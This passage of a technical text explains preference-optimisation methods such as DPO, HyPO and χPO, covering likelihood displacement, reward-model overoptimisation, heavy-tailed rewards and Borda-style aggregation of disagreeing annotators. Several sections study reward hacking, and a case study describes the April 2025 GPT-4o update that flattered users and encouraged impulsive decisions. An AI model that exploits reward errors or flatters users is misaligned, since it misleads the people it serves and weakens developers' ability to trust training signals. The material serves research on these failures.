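These are averages over three runs. HyPO also did better than DPO on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, with a length-adjusted AlpacaEval 2 win rate of 30.7% compared with 28.4%. On MT-Bench, DPO lowered the original model's score from 8.10 to 7.75, while HyPO left it almost unchanged at 8.09. Part of the gain may come from HyPO's stronger penalty rather than from measuring the penalty on the policy's own responses. Comparing the two methods at equal divergence would help separate these effects.

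### When the preferred answer becomes less likely

DPO can reduce its loss while making the preferred answer less likely. Suppose training on comparisons between C and A changes the probabilities of A, B and C from 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 to 0.20, 0.75 and 0.05. C's probability halves, but A's falls to a third of its original value, so at β = 1 the loss on records in which C won falls from 0.69 to 0.51. The probability lost by A and C goes to B, which wasn't in the comparisons. Razin, Malladi and colleagues call this likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024).

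Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Disentangled Preference Optimization Dynamics*, explain when it happens. Let $g_c$ and $g_r$ be the gradients of the log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses with respect to the network's weights. Nearly every direct alignment loss moves the weights in the direction $w_c g_c - w_r g_r$, and the losses differ only in the two positive multipliers, $w_c$ and $w_r$. After a very small step, the log-probabilities change in proportion to

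$$w_c \|g_c\|^2 - w_r\, g_c \cdot g_r \quad \text{(chosen)}, \qquad w_c\, g_c \cdot g_r - w_r \|g_r\|^2 \quad \text{(rejected)}.$$

The two gradients usually point in similar directions, since answers to the same question have much in common. Lowering the rejected answer's probability then also pulls down the chosen one. Let the cosine of the angle between the gradients be 0.8, and let the rejected response's gradient be 1.5 times as long. The outcome depends on the ratio of the multipliers:

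| $w_c / w_r$ | Chosen response | Rejected response |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1.2 | Falls | Falls |
| Between 1.2 and 1.875 | Rises | Falls |
| Above 1.875 | Rises | Rises |

DPO always has a ratio of 1, so here both responses become less likely. In general, the middle range runs from $\rho n$ to $n/\rho$, where $\rho$ is the cosine between the two responses' gradients and $n$ is the length of the rejected response's gradient divided by the length of the chosen response's. The range narrows as the gradients get closer in direction. With $n = 1.5$ and a cosine of 0.99, it would run only from 1.485 to 1.515.

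A common remedy adds $-\lambda \log \pi(y_c)$ to the loss. Shi, Land and colleagues (2024) report in *Understanding Likelihood Over-optimisation in Direct Alignment Algorithms* that Pang and others use this term, as do the developers of Llama 3.1 and NVIDIA's Nemotron. Song and colleagues describe a related approach by Liu and others that penalises the forward KL by using samples from the reference model.

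The likelihood term adds λ to $w_c$, so if λ is fixed, the ratio rises as the DPO multipliers shrink. At β = 0.1, both multipliers start at 0.05, and setting λ to 0.025 raises the ratio to 1.5, near the middle of the range in the example. Once the implicit rewards differ by 2, the DPO multipliers have fallen to about 0.012, the ratio is 3.1, and both responses become more likely. Chen and colleagues observed this pattern with contrastive preference optimisation, a loss with a built-in likelihood term.

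Their own remedy, reward calibration, adjusts the ratio $w_c/w_r$ during training. It estimates the lengths of the two gradients from the output layer, then rescales each response's contribution so that the ratio equals $n$, the midpoint of the range on a logarithmic scale. In the example, this multiplies the chosen response's contribution by 1.22 and the rejected one's by 0.82.

Calibration seems more useful for preventing failed runs than for improving successful ones. Averaged over six benchmarks, it raised Mistral-7B's score after DPO from 24.3 to 36.4. The uncalibrated DPO run had collapsed, scoring below chance on ARC, a multiple-choice science test. Uncalibrated SimPO already averaged 36.4, and calibration hardly changed that score. On Qwen2.5-7B, calibration raised the average after DPO only from 44.8 to 45.3, a small gain compared with the standard errors on several of the tests.

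A lower probability for the preferred answer isn't necessarily a fault. Song and colleagues describe a case in which the best response is missing from the dataset. We can reproduce it with a reference model that assigns equal probability to A, B and C, and a policy that gives them probabilities proportional to $e^{-\theta}$, 1 and $e^{\theta}$. The dataset compares only A and B, and B is usually preferred. At β = 1, DPO sets θ to 1 and gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.09, 0.24 and 0.67. B's probability has fallen from 0.33 to 0.24, yet the policy is exactly the KL-regularised optimum.

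DPO succeeds here because the policy links the responses in a way that matches their rewards. In Gopalan and colleagues' example, the link conflicts with the rewards, so training favours a worse response. If C were a harmful answer in Song and colleagues' case, DPO would still raise its probability, because the dataset contains no evidence about C.

To study how the likelihood of preferred answers relates to quality, Shi and colleagues trained 7- and 35-billion-parameter models with DPO, IPO and a hinge loss, then scored their answers to 433 new prompts with a reward model. The runs with the highest likelihood on preferred answers didn't have the highest win rates, and neither did the runs with the widest likelihood gaps between preferred and rejected answers. A curve fitted win rate against likelihood about 25% better than a straight line. Higher likelihood generally went with better recall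 of facts, while slightly lower likelihood went with more varied output and better results on new prompts. A likelihood term may therefore suit tasks with one correct answer better than open-ended writing.

### Comparisons of online and offline training

Offline methods such as DPO learn from a fixed dataset, while online methods such as PPO keep sampling from the policy. Rafailov and colleagues' first experiments favoured DPO, although their PPO baselines were probably weak. Later comparisons have mostly favoured online training. Song and colleagues summarise three of them from 2024, whose explanations differ:

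- Xu and others obtained better results with PPO than with DPO. They argue that reinforcement learning can reach only some of the policies that minimise the DPO loss, and that these are often the desirable ones.
- Tang and others, in a separate paper from their work on generalised losses, repeatedly found an advantage for online methods. After testing several possible causes, they attributed it to on-policy sampling.
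- Tajwar and others found that on-policy sampling and losses that contrast good and bad responses have separate benefits, and they recommend combining them.

HyPO can test part of this disagreement because it only adds to DPO a KL penalty measured on the policy's own samples. It outperforms DPO, which suggests that some of the advantage of online training comes from measuring the penalty on those samples. But Song and colleagues acknowledge that PPO still achieves higher win rates on the summarisation task, so the penalty probably doesn't explain the whole gap.

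PPO also has a reward model that scores the new samples. Lin and others (2024), cited by Yang and colleagues, found that DPO's implicit reward generalises significantly worse than a separate reward model when the test data differ from the training data. A separate model could therefore give useful guidance on responses that no annotator has seen. Gopalan and colleagues' analysis suggests that a separate reward model also helps because it isn't limited to what the policy can express.

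These explanations could all be partly right, and comparing complete PPO and DPO pipelines can't separate them because the pipelines differ in several ways. A more informative experiment would be to train a policy with DPO, then use its implicit reward to run reinforcement learning from the original reference model. Comparing the result with the DPO policy would show how much fresh sampling adds on its own. Repeating the reinforcement learning with a separate reward model, trained on the same comparisons, would show how much that model adds.

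## What happens when a learned reward is pushed too far

A reward model makes errors, and optimising against it tends to select responses that the model overrates. Suppose a response's learned reward is its true reward plus an independent error, and both are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. If we draw 16 responses and keep the one with the highest learned reward, that reward is on average 2.5 above the mean, of which 1.25 is true reward and 1.25 is error. The errors average out over all possible responses, but we chose this one partly because its error was high.

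Errors of this kind waste half the effort, but the responses still improve. A large error on a bad response can do real damage. Let us add a response D to the running example. The reference model gives it once in 1,000 attempts, and A, B and C keep their old proportions. People dislike D, so its true reward is −2, but the reward model has seen almost nothing like it and scores it at 4. The learned rewards of A, B and C are correct. The KL-regularised optimum for the learned reward is then:

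| β | Probability of D | Learned reward | True reward | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.1% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.5% | 0.78 | 0.74 | 0.07 |
| 1 | 2.5% | 1.14 | 0.99 | 0.35 |
| 0.75 | 6.1% | 1.43 | 1.06 | 0.69 |
| 0.5 | 26% | 2.23 | 0.64 | 2.03 |
| 0.25 | 97% | 3.93 | −1.87 | 6.59 |

The learned reward rises with each row of the table, while the true reward peaks near β = 0.75 and then falls sharply. Every row is an exact optimum, so overoptimisation can occur even without a fault in the training algorithm.

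### Measuring the curve

Tracing such a curve with human judges would take a huge number of labels. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) replaced the judges with a "gold" model, the 6-billion-parameter reward model from InstructGPT. This model scored 100,000 pairs of responses, and the higher-scoring response in each pair was always labelled as preferred. The researchers trained reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on these labels, holding back a tenth for testing. They then optimised against the smaller models and tracked the gold score.

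They used two methods, best-of-$n$ sampling and PPO. With $d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})}$ and the starting policy's gold score set to zero, the curves that fitted best were

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\mathrm{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b \log d).$$

The constants $a$ and $b$ differ between methods and reward models. Roughly, $a$ measures how quickly the gold score improves at first, and $b$ measures how strongly overoptimisation lowers it. The best-of-$n$ curve peaks at $d = a/(2b)$ and returns to zero at twice that distance, or four times the KL divergence at the peak. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at $d = e^{a/b - 1}$ and returns to zero at about 7.4 times the KL divergence at its peak.

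Gao and colleagues found these formulas by trial and error, and the second can't be right near zero divergence, where its slope becomes infinite. But they proposed the first after seeing results only up to $n = 1{,}000$ (a divergence of about 6), and it then predicted the results up to $n = 60{,}000$ (a divergence of about 10).

Larger reward models led to higher gold scores. For reinforcement learning, the same value of $a$ fitted reward models of every size, so the improvement came from a smaller $b$. More data also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size barely beat chance. Making four passes over the same data didn't raise the gold score compared with one pass, while using four times as much data raised it substantially.

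In these experiments, a 6-billion-parameter policy gained less from optimisation than a 1.2-billion-parameter one because it started from a better position. Its gold score peaked at almost the same divergence, and the gap between learned and gold scores was also nearly the same. This is reassuring, since a larger policy might be expected to be better at finding errors in the learned reward, but the experiments compared only two policy sizes.

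Gao and colleagues found that changing the KL penalty coefficient changed how far the policy moved, but had no measurable effect on the gold score at a given divergence. The penalty therefore worked like stopping training early. Runs with a penalty did reach a higher learned reward at the same divergence. Because the gold score did not improve, Gao and colleagues set the penalty to zero in their other experiments, but they warned that the result may be sensitive to training settings.

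KL divergence is also a poor way to compare methods. Reinforcement learning needed a much larger KL divergence than best-of-$n$ to reach the same gold score. Plotting gold score against learned reward made the two methods look much more alike, although reinforcement learning eventually reached a higher peak gold score.

Gao and colleagues prove that if the errors in the learned reward are independent and normally distributed, the expected true reward always rises with the learned reward, as in the example of 16 responses. The decline must therefore come from errors with a different distribution, or from errors that depend on how good the response is, like the one on D.

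### How much optimisation the data can support

Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for the effect of data size. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. In their model, each possible response has an independent, normally distributed true reward with standard deviation $\sigma$, and any given prompt makes a random fraction $p$ of the responses relevant. With $M$ comparisons and a KL divergence of at most $K$, they prove that no policy can improve on the reference model's average reward by more than

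$$\sigma \sqrt{2 \min\{K,\; \log(1 + 2pM)\}}.$$

The first limit is the square root of the divergence. The second arises because $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ responses, and the best of a group of random draws improves only slowly as the group grows. Once $K$ exceeds the logarithm, moving further from the reference model cannot raise the upper bound.

Suppose 1% of responses are relevant to a prompt. With 3,000 comparisons, the useful divergence is at most about 4.1, and with 300,000 it is at most about 8.7. A hundred times more data therefore raises the largest possible gain by only about 45%. Developers rarely choose β based on the size of their preference dataset, but on this account they should loosen the penalty as the dataset grows.

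To test the formula, Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and trained Qwen3 reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on up to 300,000 comparisons. The formula explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the gains and fitted clearly better than linear or square-root growth in $M$. It also fitted well when the labels were noisy, and for both best-of-$n$ and a reweighted policy.

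The theory better explains why gains level off than why they reverse. Aouad and colleagues also construct a dataset and a learned reward that come within a constant factor of the ceiling at every $K$. In that construction, too large a divergence budget is wasted but does no serious harm. The construction does not include responses like D, which have a high score and no support in the data.

### The same curve without a reward model

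Direct alignment losses can also be over-optimised, even though they have no separate reward model to exploit. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues trained Pythia models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on a summarisation dataset with DPO, IPO and SLiC, using seven values of β. They measured quality by how often GPT-4 preferred the model's summaries to the ones in the dataset.

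With all three losses, quality rose and then fell as the policy diverged further from the reference model. With a small β, it often peaked after only a quarter of one pass over the data. The 1-billion-parameter model deteriorated almost at once, while the largest model showed little or no decline when trained with IPO. IPO generally kept the policy closer to the reference model than the other losses did, as we would expect from its finite target gap.

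Gao's formula for reinforcement learning also fitted these win rates, with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence. A quadratic in $d$, the shape Gao found for best-of-$n$, fitted about as well as the reinforcement learning formula, so the data don't favour either.

For a given model size, the usual training statistics, loss and implicit reward accuracy, did not predict which policy wrote the best summaries. Correcting for length changed the curve but did not remove the decline, so the models had learned to exploit more than length. Rafailov and colleagues attribute the decline to the loss itself, which leaves the probabilities of responses outside the dataset largely undetermined. Developers who use DPO therefore need to evaluate fresh samples during training, even though DPO doesn't need them to compute its loss.

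### When the KL penalty fails completely

The KL penalty grows as a policy makes rare responses more common. Whether it protects against errors in the learned reward depends on how quickly errors become rarer as they get larger. The result in *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) is named after Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

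A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding $t$ shrinks more slowly than any exponential $e^{-st}$ with $s > 0$. If the learned reward is heavy-tailed under the reference model, a policy can reach any average reward with an arbitrarily small KL divergence from that model by giving very high-scoring responses on very rare occasions.

Suppose a policy gives responses with a learned reward above $t$ with probability $10/t$ and otherwise behaves like the reference model. This raises its average reward by at least about 10. The cost depends on the tail:

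| Threshold $t$ | Chance of a response above $t$ | KL divergence if the original chance was $t^{-3}$ | KL divergence if it was $e^{-t}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 1.06 | 9.7 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 | 9.9 |
| 100,000 | 0.01% | 0.002 | 10.0 |

With the heavy tail, the divergence falls towards zero, so no β makes the strategy unattractive. The formula for the KL-regularised optimum also fails, because the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ under the reference model is infinite. If the true reward has a light tail, a policy with almost no divergence from the reference model can have an enormous learned reward, but its true reward must be almost the same as the reference model's.

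The theorem proves that such policies exist, not that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues think training would more often raise both the reward and the divergence. Real responses also have a maximum length, so their rewards are bounded and can be only approximately heavy-tailed. Bounding the reward removes the problem but causes another if the true stakes are heavy-tailed. An agent that trades shares, for example, would have no reason to avoid a ruinous loss beyond the bound.

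"Catastrophic Goodhart" tested two open reward models for heavy tails and mostly found roughly normally distributed scores. One test, which fed random tokens to the 7-billion-parameter Starling model, was ambiguous. The paper also reports a search for token sequences that Starling would score highly. Outputting the highest-scoring sequence 1% of the time would have raised the average reward by less than 0.03, at a divergence of about 13.

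Light-tailed error alone does not explain why Gao's gold scores fell, either. If the error is light-tailed and independent of the true reward, and the true reward has no upper limit, lowering β makes the true reward grow without limit. Kwa and colleagues think the scores probably fell because errors depend on quality. Open reward models might also have heavy tails that a better search would find, or OpenAI's models might have had heavy tails even though the open ones did not.

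An example from Kwa and colleagues shows that the true reward can stop improving even when the learned reward's error depends only slightly on it. True rewards have a standard normal distribution. The learned reward is exact except for mediocre responses, those with true rewards between −1 and 1, whose scores include a normal error with a standard deviation of 2. The error averages zero at every level of quality, but nearly every response with a very high score is a mediocre one with a large positive error, because excellent responses are much rarer. Kwa and colleagues say the average true reward approaches 0 as the required score rises. It should approach 1, since a mediocre response at the top of its range needs a slightly smaller error to reach the same score, but the true reward stops improving in either case.

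### The case for a chi-squared penalty

Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, argue that the KL penalty is too weak and propose the chi-squared divergence,

$$\chi^2(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}\right] - 1.$$

The chi-squared divergence averages the ratio of an answer's probability under the trained policy to its probability under the reference model, then subtracts 1. The KL divergence averages the logarithm of that ratio. If the reference model answers D one time in 1,000, a policy that always answers D has a KL divergence of 6.9 and a chi-squared divergence of 999.

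The larger number is the relevant one for reward errors. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality,

$$\text{average error under } \pi \;\le\; \sqrt{\big(1 + \chi^2(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})\big) \times \text{mean squared error under } \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}.$$

The reward model overrates D by 6, but the reference model seldom gives D, so the mean squared error is only 0.036. For the policy that always answers D, the right side is $\sqrt{1000 \times 0.036} = 6$, which equals the policy's actual error.

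Under a penalty of $\beta\chi^2/2$, a response's probability grows only linearly with its reward, not exponentially as under the KL penalty, and poor responses can drop to zero. The two penalties give very different results on the example:

| β | Probability of D, KL | True reward, KL | Probability of D, chi-squared | True reward, chi-squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5% | 0.99 | 0.4% | 0.94 |
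| 0.5 | 26% | 0.64 | 0.8% | 1.37 |
| 0.1 | almost 100% | −2.00 | 3.0% | 1.88 |
| 0.01 | almost 100% | −2.00 | 21% | 1.17 |

The best true reward is 1.06 with the KL penalty and 1.88 with chi-squared, because chi-squared lets the policy favour C before D dominates. A small enough β still leads to overoptimisation. The penalty also holds back a rare response whether it is overrated or excellent. If D had a true reward of 4, the chi-squared policy at β = 0.1 would still produce it only 3% of the time.

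Huang and colleagues turn this into a direct loss called χPO by replacing each log-ratio in DPO with the ratio plus its logarithm and limiting the gap between the two responses. The logarithm stays because it keeps every probability above zero, which the derivation needs. Let $J$ be the average true reward, $\hat\pi$ the trained policy and $\pi'$ any policy we might compare it with. With $n$ comparisons and a well-chosen β, the shortfall satisfies, up to a constant,

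$$J(\pi') - J(\hat\pi) \;\lesssim\; V e^{2R} \sqrt{\frac{\big(1 + \chi^2(\pi' \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})\big)\, \log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}}.$$

Here $R$ is the largest possible reward, $V$ limits the gaps between implicit rewards, $|\Pi|$ is the number of policies the network can represent, and δ is the chance that the guarantee fails. The guarantee depends only on how well the data cover $\pi'$, whereas the corresponding guarantees for DPO require the data to cover every policy that training might produce. The factor $1 + \chi^2$ is 10 for a policy that always answers C and 1,000 for one that always answers D, so matching the second takes about 100 times as many comparisons as matching the first. Huang and colleagues also show that adding a likelihood term to DPO, a common remedy, doesn't give this protection for realistic networks.

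The guarantee assumes that preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model, that responses are drawn from the reference model, and that the network can represent the ideal policy. The factor $e^{2R}$ is about 22,000 when the largest reward is 5, so the formula isn't useful for estimating how many labels to buy. Choosing the best β requires knowing how well the data cover $\pi'$, and Huang and colleagues don't know how to estimate that coverage from data.

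Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, reach the same penalty from a different starting point. They require only that the learned and true rewards have a positive correlation $\rho$ on the reference model's behaviour. They define reward hacking as optimisation of the learned reward that leaves the true reward below the reference model's. The correlation in the example is 0.96, so a high correlation alone does little to prevent reward hacking.

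Let $\Delta$ and $\hat\Delta$ be the policy's gains over the reference model in true and learned reward, each divided by that reward's standard deviation under the reference model. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that

$$\Delta \;\ge\; \frac{1}{\rho}\left(\hat\Delta - \sqrt{(1 - \rho^2)\, \chi^2(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})}\right).$$

For the chi-squared policy at β = 0.1, the bound guarantees a gain in true reward of at least 1.01, and the actual gain is 1.38. For the KL policy at β = 0.25, the bound allows a loss of up to 2.40, and the actual loss is 2.36. The bound is informative in both cases, but a developer who can't observe the true reward has to estimate the correlation to compute it.

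An experiment tested the idea on a language model, using a large reward model as the true reward and a smaller one as the learned reward. The median true reward over five runs was 16.37 for the reference model and 9.16 after training without a penalty. With the best coefficient for each penalty, it was 16.81 for KL and 16.94 for chi-squared. Preventing collapse mattered far more than the choice of penalty, and the difference of 0.13 between the two penalties is smaller than the spread of 0.27 across the KL runs. The chi-squared runs were more consistent, with a spread of 0.07.

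The larger gains came in simulations with many steps, where Laidlaw and colleagues penalised a policy for differing from the starting policy in the situations it reached as well as in its actions. In a simulation of insulin dosing, penalties on actions alone failed to improve on the starting policy, because small reductions in each dose added up and led to dangerous glucose levels. The two kinds of penalty are the same for a single answer to a prompt, but they may differ for language models that act as agents over many steps.

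### Splitting the error into three parts

Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, ask how far the objective measured during training can be from its true value. They divide the difference into three parts:

- Sampling error comes from using a limited number of prompts and responses.
- Reward shift is the reward model's average error on the trained policy's responses.
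- KL clipping error arises when developers cap extreme log-ratios in the divergence penalty. This cap is separate from PPO's clip, which applies to updates.

For rewards between 0 and 1, $n$ prompts, $k$ responses to each and log-ratios capped at $\pm\tau$, the sampling error is, with probability $1 - \delta$, at most

$$(1 + 2\beta\tau)\left(1 + \frac{1}{\sqrt{k}}\right)\sqrt{\frac{\log(4/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

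With β = 0.1, τ = 5 and δ = 0.05, sampling four responses to each of 1,000 prompts gives a bound of 0.14. Sampling one response to each of 4,000 prompts gives 0.09 for the same number of responses, so adding new prompts tightens the bound more than adding responses to the same prompts. A lower cap reduces this error but increases the clipping error, which more samples can't remove.

The bound on reward shift is the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality from the chi-squared argument. Better preference data reduce the error under the distribution that produced the data, but the chi-squared factor multiplies the remaining error. Tang and colleagues also split this factor into one part for the change in prompts and another for the change in policy. Because the two parts multiply, moderate changes in both can together cause a severe problem.

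For heavily trained policies, the bound is far too loose to be useful. The average probability ratio, $1 + \chi^2$, is at least $e^{\mathrm{KL}}$, and Song and colleagues' summarisation policies had KL divergences of 27 or more. If the preference data came from the reference model, the bound would multiply the reward model's typical error by more than 700,000, even though the rewards can differ by at most 1. Those policies still produced good summaries. In practice, reward errors must be far less concentrated on the responses the policy is most likely to produce than the worst case allows, and none of these theories explains why.

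### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, and the new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes in unusual detail how this happened. The company completed the rollout on 25 April, saw the problem by 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day.

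The update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable responses. In OpenAI's early assessment, this signal and other changes together weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Each change had looked beneficial when the company tested it separately. ChatGPT's memory of past conversations also made the flattery worse in some cases.

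OpenAI's automated tests generally looked good, but none of those required for release measured sycophancy. The small number of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but the company released it because of the positive user results.

The user trial was a weak check on this mistake because it relied partly on the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that had helped train the model. An answer that pleased people without helping them could score well in both training and the trial. Gao and colleagues could see the decline only because they had a gold score that was not used in training.

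A stronger KL penalty might not have helped much, because the penalty works best against responses that the reference model rarely gives, and flattery is common. Raising the share of flattering answers from 30% to 60%, while keeping relative probabilities fixed within the flattering and non-flattering groups, gives a KL divergence of only 0.19 and a chi-squared divergence of only 0.43. The problem looks more like a wrong weight in a sum of rewards than like a model finding a strange response that the reward overrates. OpenAI published no divergence measurements and no experiments that isolate the thumbs signal, so how much that signal contributed is uncertain.

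OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and block launches over behavioural problems, including those involving deception and personality, even when user trials look good. It also promised to give more weight to hands-on testing and to try an optional early-access phase. In an earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to long-term user satisfaction. Long-term satisfaction is closer to what people want but harder to turn into a reward, because how satisfied a user is after several weeks is difficult to trace back to a single answer.

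The risk of sycophancy would remain without users' votes. Olmo 3 also became more sycophantic after DPO, although a fixed rule or another model had chosen nearly all the preferred responses in its training data.

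## When people disagree or their preferences form cycles

Even careful, honest labels can produce a reward that serves people badly, because people may want different things. Suppose 70% of people value answer A over answer B by 1 unit, 30% value B over A by 10 units, and each person's choices follow the Bradley-Terry model. People in the majority choose A 73% of the time, and people in the minority almost never do. The pooled chance that somebody chooses A is

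$$0.7\,\sigma(1) + 0.3\,\sigma(-10) \approx 0.512.$$

A reward model trained on these choices scores A about 0.05 higher than B. But B's average utility, the value of an answer averaged over everyone, is 0.3 × 10 − 0.7 × 1 = 2.3 units higher than A's. With a small enough β, the KL-regularised optimum would still give A almost every time.

The strength of the minority's preference hardly changes the pooled rate at which people choose A, because the logistic function flattens out. The rate stays at about 51% whether the minority values B over A by 5 units or by 500. It would be the same if everyone valued A over B by 0.05 units, and then A would be the better answer on average. Researchers cannot distinguish these two populations by collecting more comparisons of this kind.

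### Pooled training as a Borda count

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects people's judgements but isn't part of the reward model's input, such as who the annotator is or what instructions they followed. They prove that an unrestricted reward model trained on unlimited comparisons of randomly chosen pairs ranks responses by their Borda count, which is a response's average chance of being preferred to the others. The term "Borda count" comes from a voting rule that gives candidates points for their place in each voter's ranking.

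With only two responses, the Borda winner is whichever the majority chooses. With three, it can be a response that loses to another by a clear majority. Suppose 60% of people rank three responses in the order A, B, C and 40% rank them B, C, A:

| Response | Chosen over A | Chosen over B | Chosen over C | Average | Fitted reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% | 0 |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% | 0.31 |
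| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% | −1.24 |

Most people prefer A to each of the others, which makes it the Condorcet winner, yet B gets the highest reward. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists this among the known failures that preference training inherits from Borda voting. B is a defensible choice, since nobody ranks it last and 40% of people rank A last. C's influence on the result is harder to justify, because A's reward would be 0.41 higher than B's if the dataset compared only A and B.

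Borda voting also gives people a reason to misreport their preferences. If A's supporters claimed to prefer C to B, B's average would drop to 40% and A would win.

Siththaranjan and colleagues show that the Borda order matches the order of average utility if disagreement acts like random noise with the same distribution for every response. The two orders can differ when a few people care much more than the rest. In their example, a chatbot advises school students on university admissions. Most of its users come from wealthy families and slightly prefer answers that leave out a grant for low-income students, so training teaches the chatbot to mention the grant less, which greatly harms the students who need it.

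The Borda count differs from average utility because it averages percentiles. A percentile shows where a response falls among one person's own utilities, so a response can't rise above first place however much that person values it. Siththaranjan and colleagues say this may sometimes be an advantage, since catering to people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. They also prove that no other algorithm can always recover the order of average utility from comparisons with hidden context.

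### Learning a distribution of rewards

Their proposal, distributional preference learning, gives each response a distribution of scores instead of a single one. In one version, the network outputs a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $s$, and the loss for a pair is

$$-\log \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_c - \mu_r}{\sqrt{s_c^2 + s_r^2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution and the subscripts mark the chosen and rejected responses. Another version, called categorical, assigns probabilities to a fixed set of scores.

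They tested both on Anthropic's HH-RLHF data, where annotators judged half the pairs on helpfulness and half on harmlessness. The reward models didn't know which standard applied to which pair. The table shows how often a reward model scored a harmful response above a safe one, on prompts designed to trick a model into misbehaving:

| Reward model | Labels | Harmful response scored higher | Accuracy on helpfulness |
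|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Ordinary | Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Ordinary | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Categorical | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Categorical, using the 1st percentile | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

Learning a distribution of scores helped only when the researchers used its lowest scores, but the method did detect the mixture of standards. In the version with means and standard deviations, differences between responses explained 89% of the variation in scores for the helpfulness data and 77% for the harmlessness data, but only 53% for the two combined.

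The experiment tested reward models, not policies trained on them. Using the 1st percentile is also a political choice when the hidden context is the annotator's identity, because it gives a small group that strongly dislikes a response a near-veto over it. This seems reasonable for bomb-making instructions but less so for jokes.

### Telling groups of annotators apart

A developer might prefer to identify the groups behind the labels and deal with each separately, but anonymous comparisons are poor evidence of which groups exist. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, point out that an even split could come from people who all choose at random, from two halves with fixed and opposite tastes, or from people with no preference who had to pick something. One anonymous choice per person gives the same data in all three cases. The agreement rates that datasets report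 are similarly ambiguous.

Asking different questions can resolve the ambiguity. Allowing people to answer "no preference" identifies the third case, and asking the same person twice separates the first two. In the 70/30 example, two different people disagree about A and B 50% of the time, but a person asked twice gives two different answers only 28% of the time. If everyone had the same slight preference for A, both rates would be 50%. Asking twice would therefore show that the disagreement is lasting, but not that the minority cares ten times as much. Saravanan and colleagues assume that a person's second answer is independent of the first, but real annotators may remember their first answer. They tested their method only on simulated data.

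*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) proves that, without information about annotators, no estimator that minimises an average loss can reliably recover how much reward differences vary between users. Distributional preference learning is an estimator of this kind, so the spread it estimates must depend partly on the assumed shape of the distribution.

In *On the identifiability of mixtures of ranking models*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) prove that pairwise choice rates determine the sizes and rewards of two Bradley-Terry groups, except for a negligible set of special cases. *Recent advances in the Bradley--Terry Model* (2026) calls this generic identifiability, as opposed to strict identifiability, which allows no exceptions. One exception is two equally sized groups with exactly opposite rewards, for which every pair splits 50–50 however strongly people feel.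 The claim in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* that only rankings of three or more responses can identify the groups is therefore too strong as a general rule.

The result also requires enough responses to each prompt. With $n$ responses, two groups have $2n - 1$ unknowns (their rewards and relative size), and there are $n(n-1)/2$ pairwise rates. Four responses are too few because they give six rates for seven unknowns, while five give ten rates for nine. Most preference datasets have only two responses per prompt, so a developer would have to assume that the same groups and tastes recur across prompts.

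Rankings help because they link several judgements by the same person. Suppose half the population ranks three responses in the order A, B, C and the other half in the reverse order. Every pair splits evenly, as it would if all six possible rankings were equally common. The rankings distinguish the two cases, because B is in the middle of every ranking in the first case but only a third of them in the second. Even complete rankings don't always identify the groups in a population, however. *Learning Mixtures of Plackett-Luce Models* (2016) shows that different mixtures can produce the same distribution of rankings, and advises caution when interpreting the groups such a model finds.

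### A cycle that no reward can fit

Groups with perfectly consistent preferences can form an inconsistent population. Suppose three equal groups rank X, Y and Z as follows:

- The first group prefers X to Y and Y to Z.
- The second group prefers Y to Z and Z to X.
- The third group prefers Z to X and X to Y.

Suppose two thirds of people prefer X to Y, two thirds prefer Y to Z, and two thirds prefer Z to X. No single reward can match all three majorities, because it would have to satisfy $r(X) > r(Y) > r(Z) > r(X)$. The best Bradley-Terry fit gives all three responses the same reward and predicts an even split for every pair.

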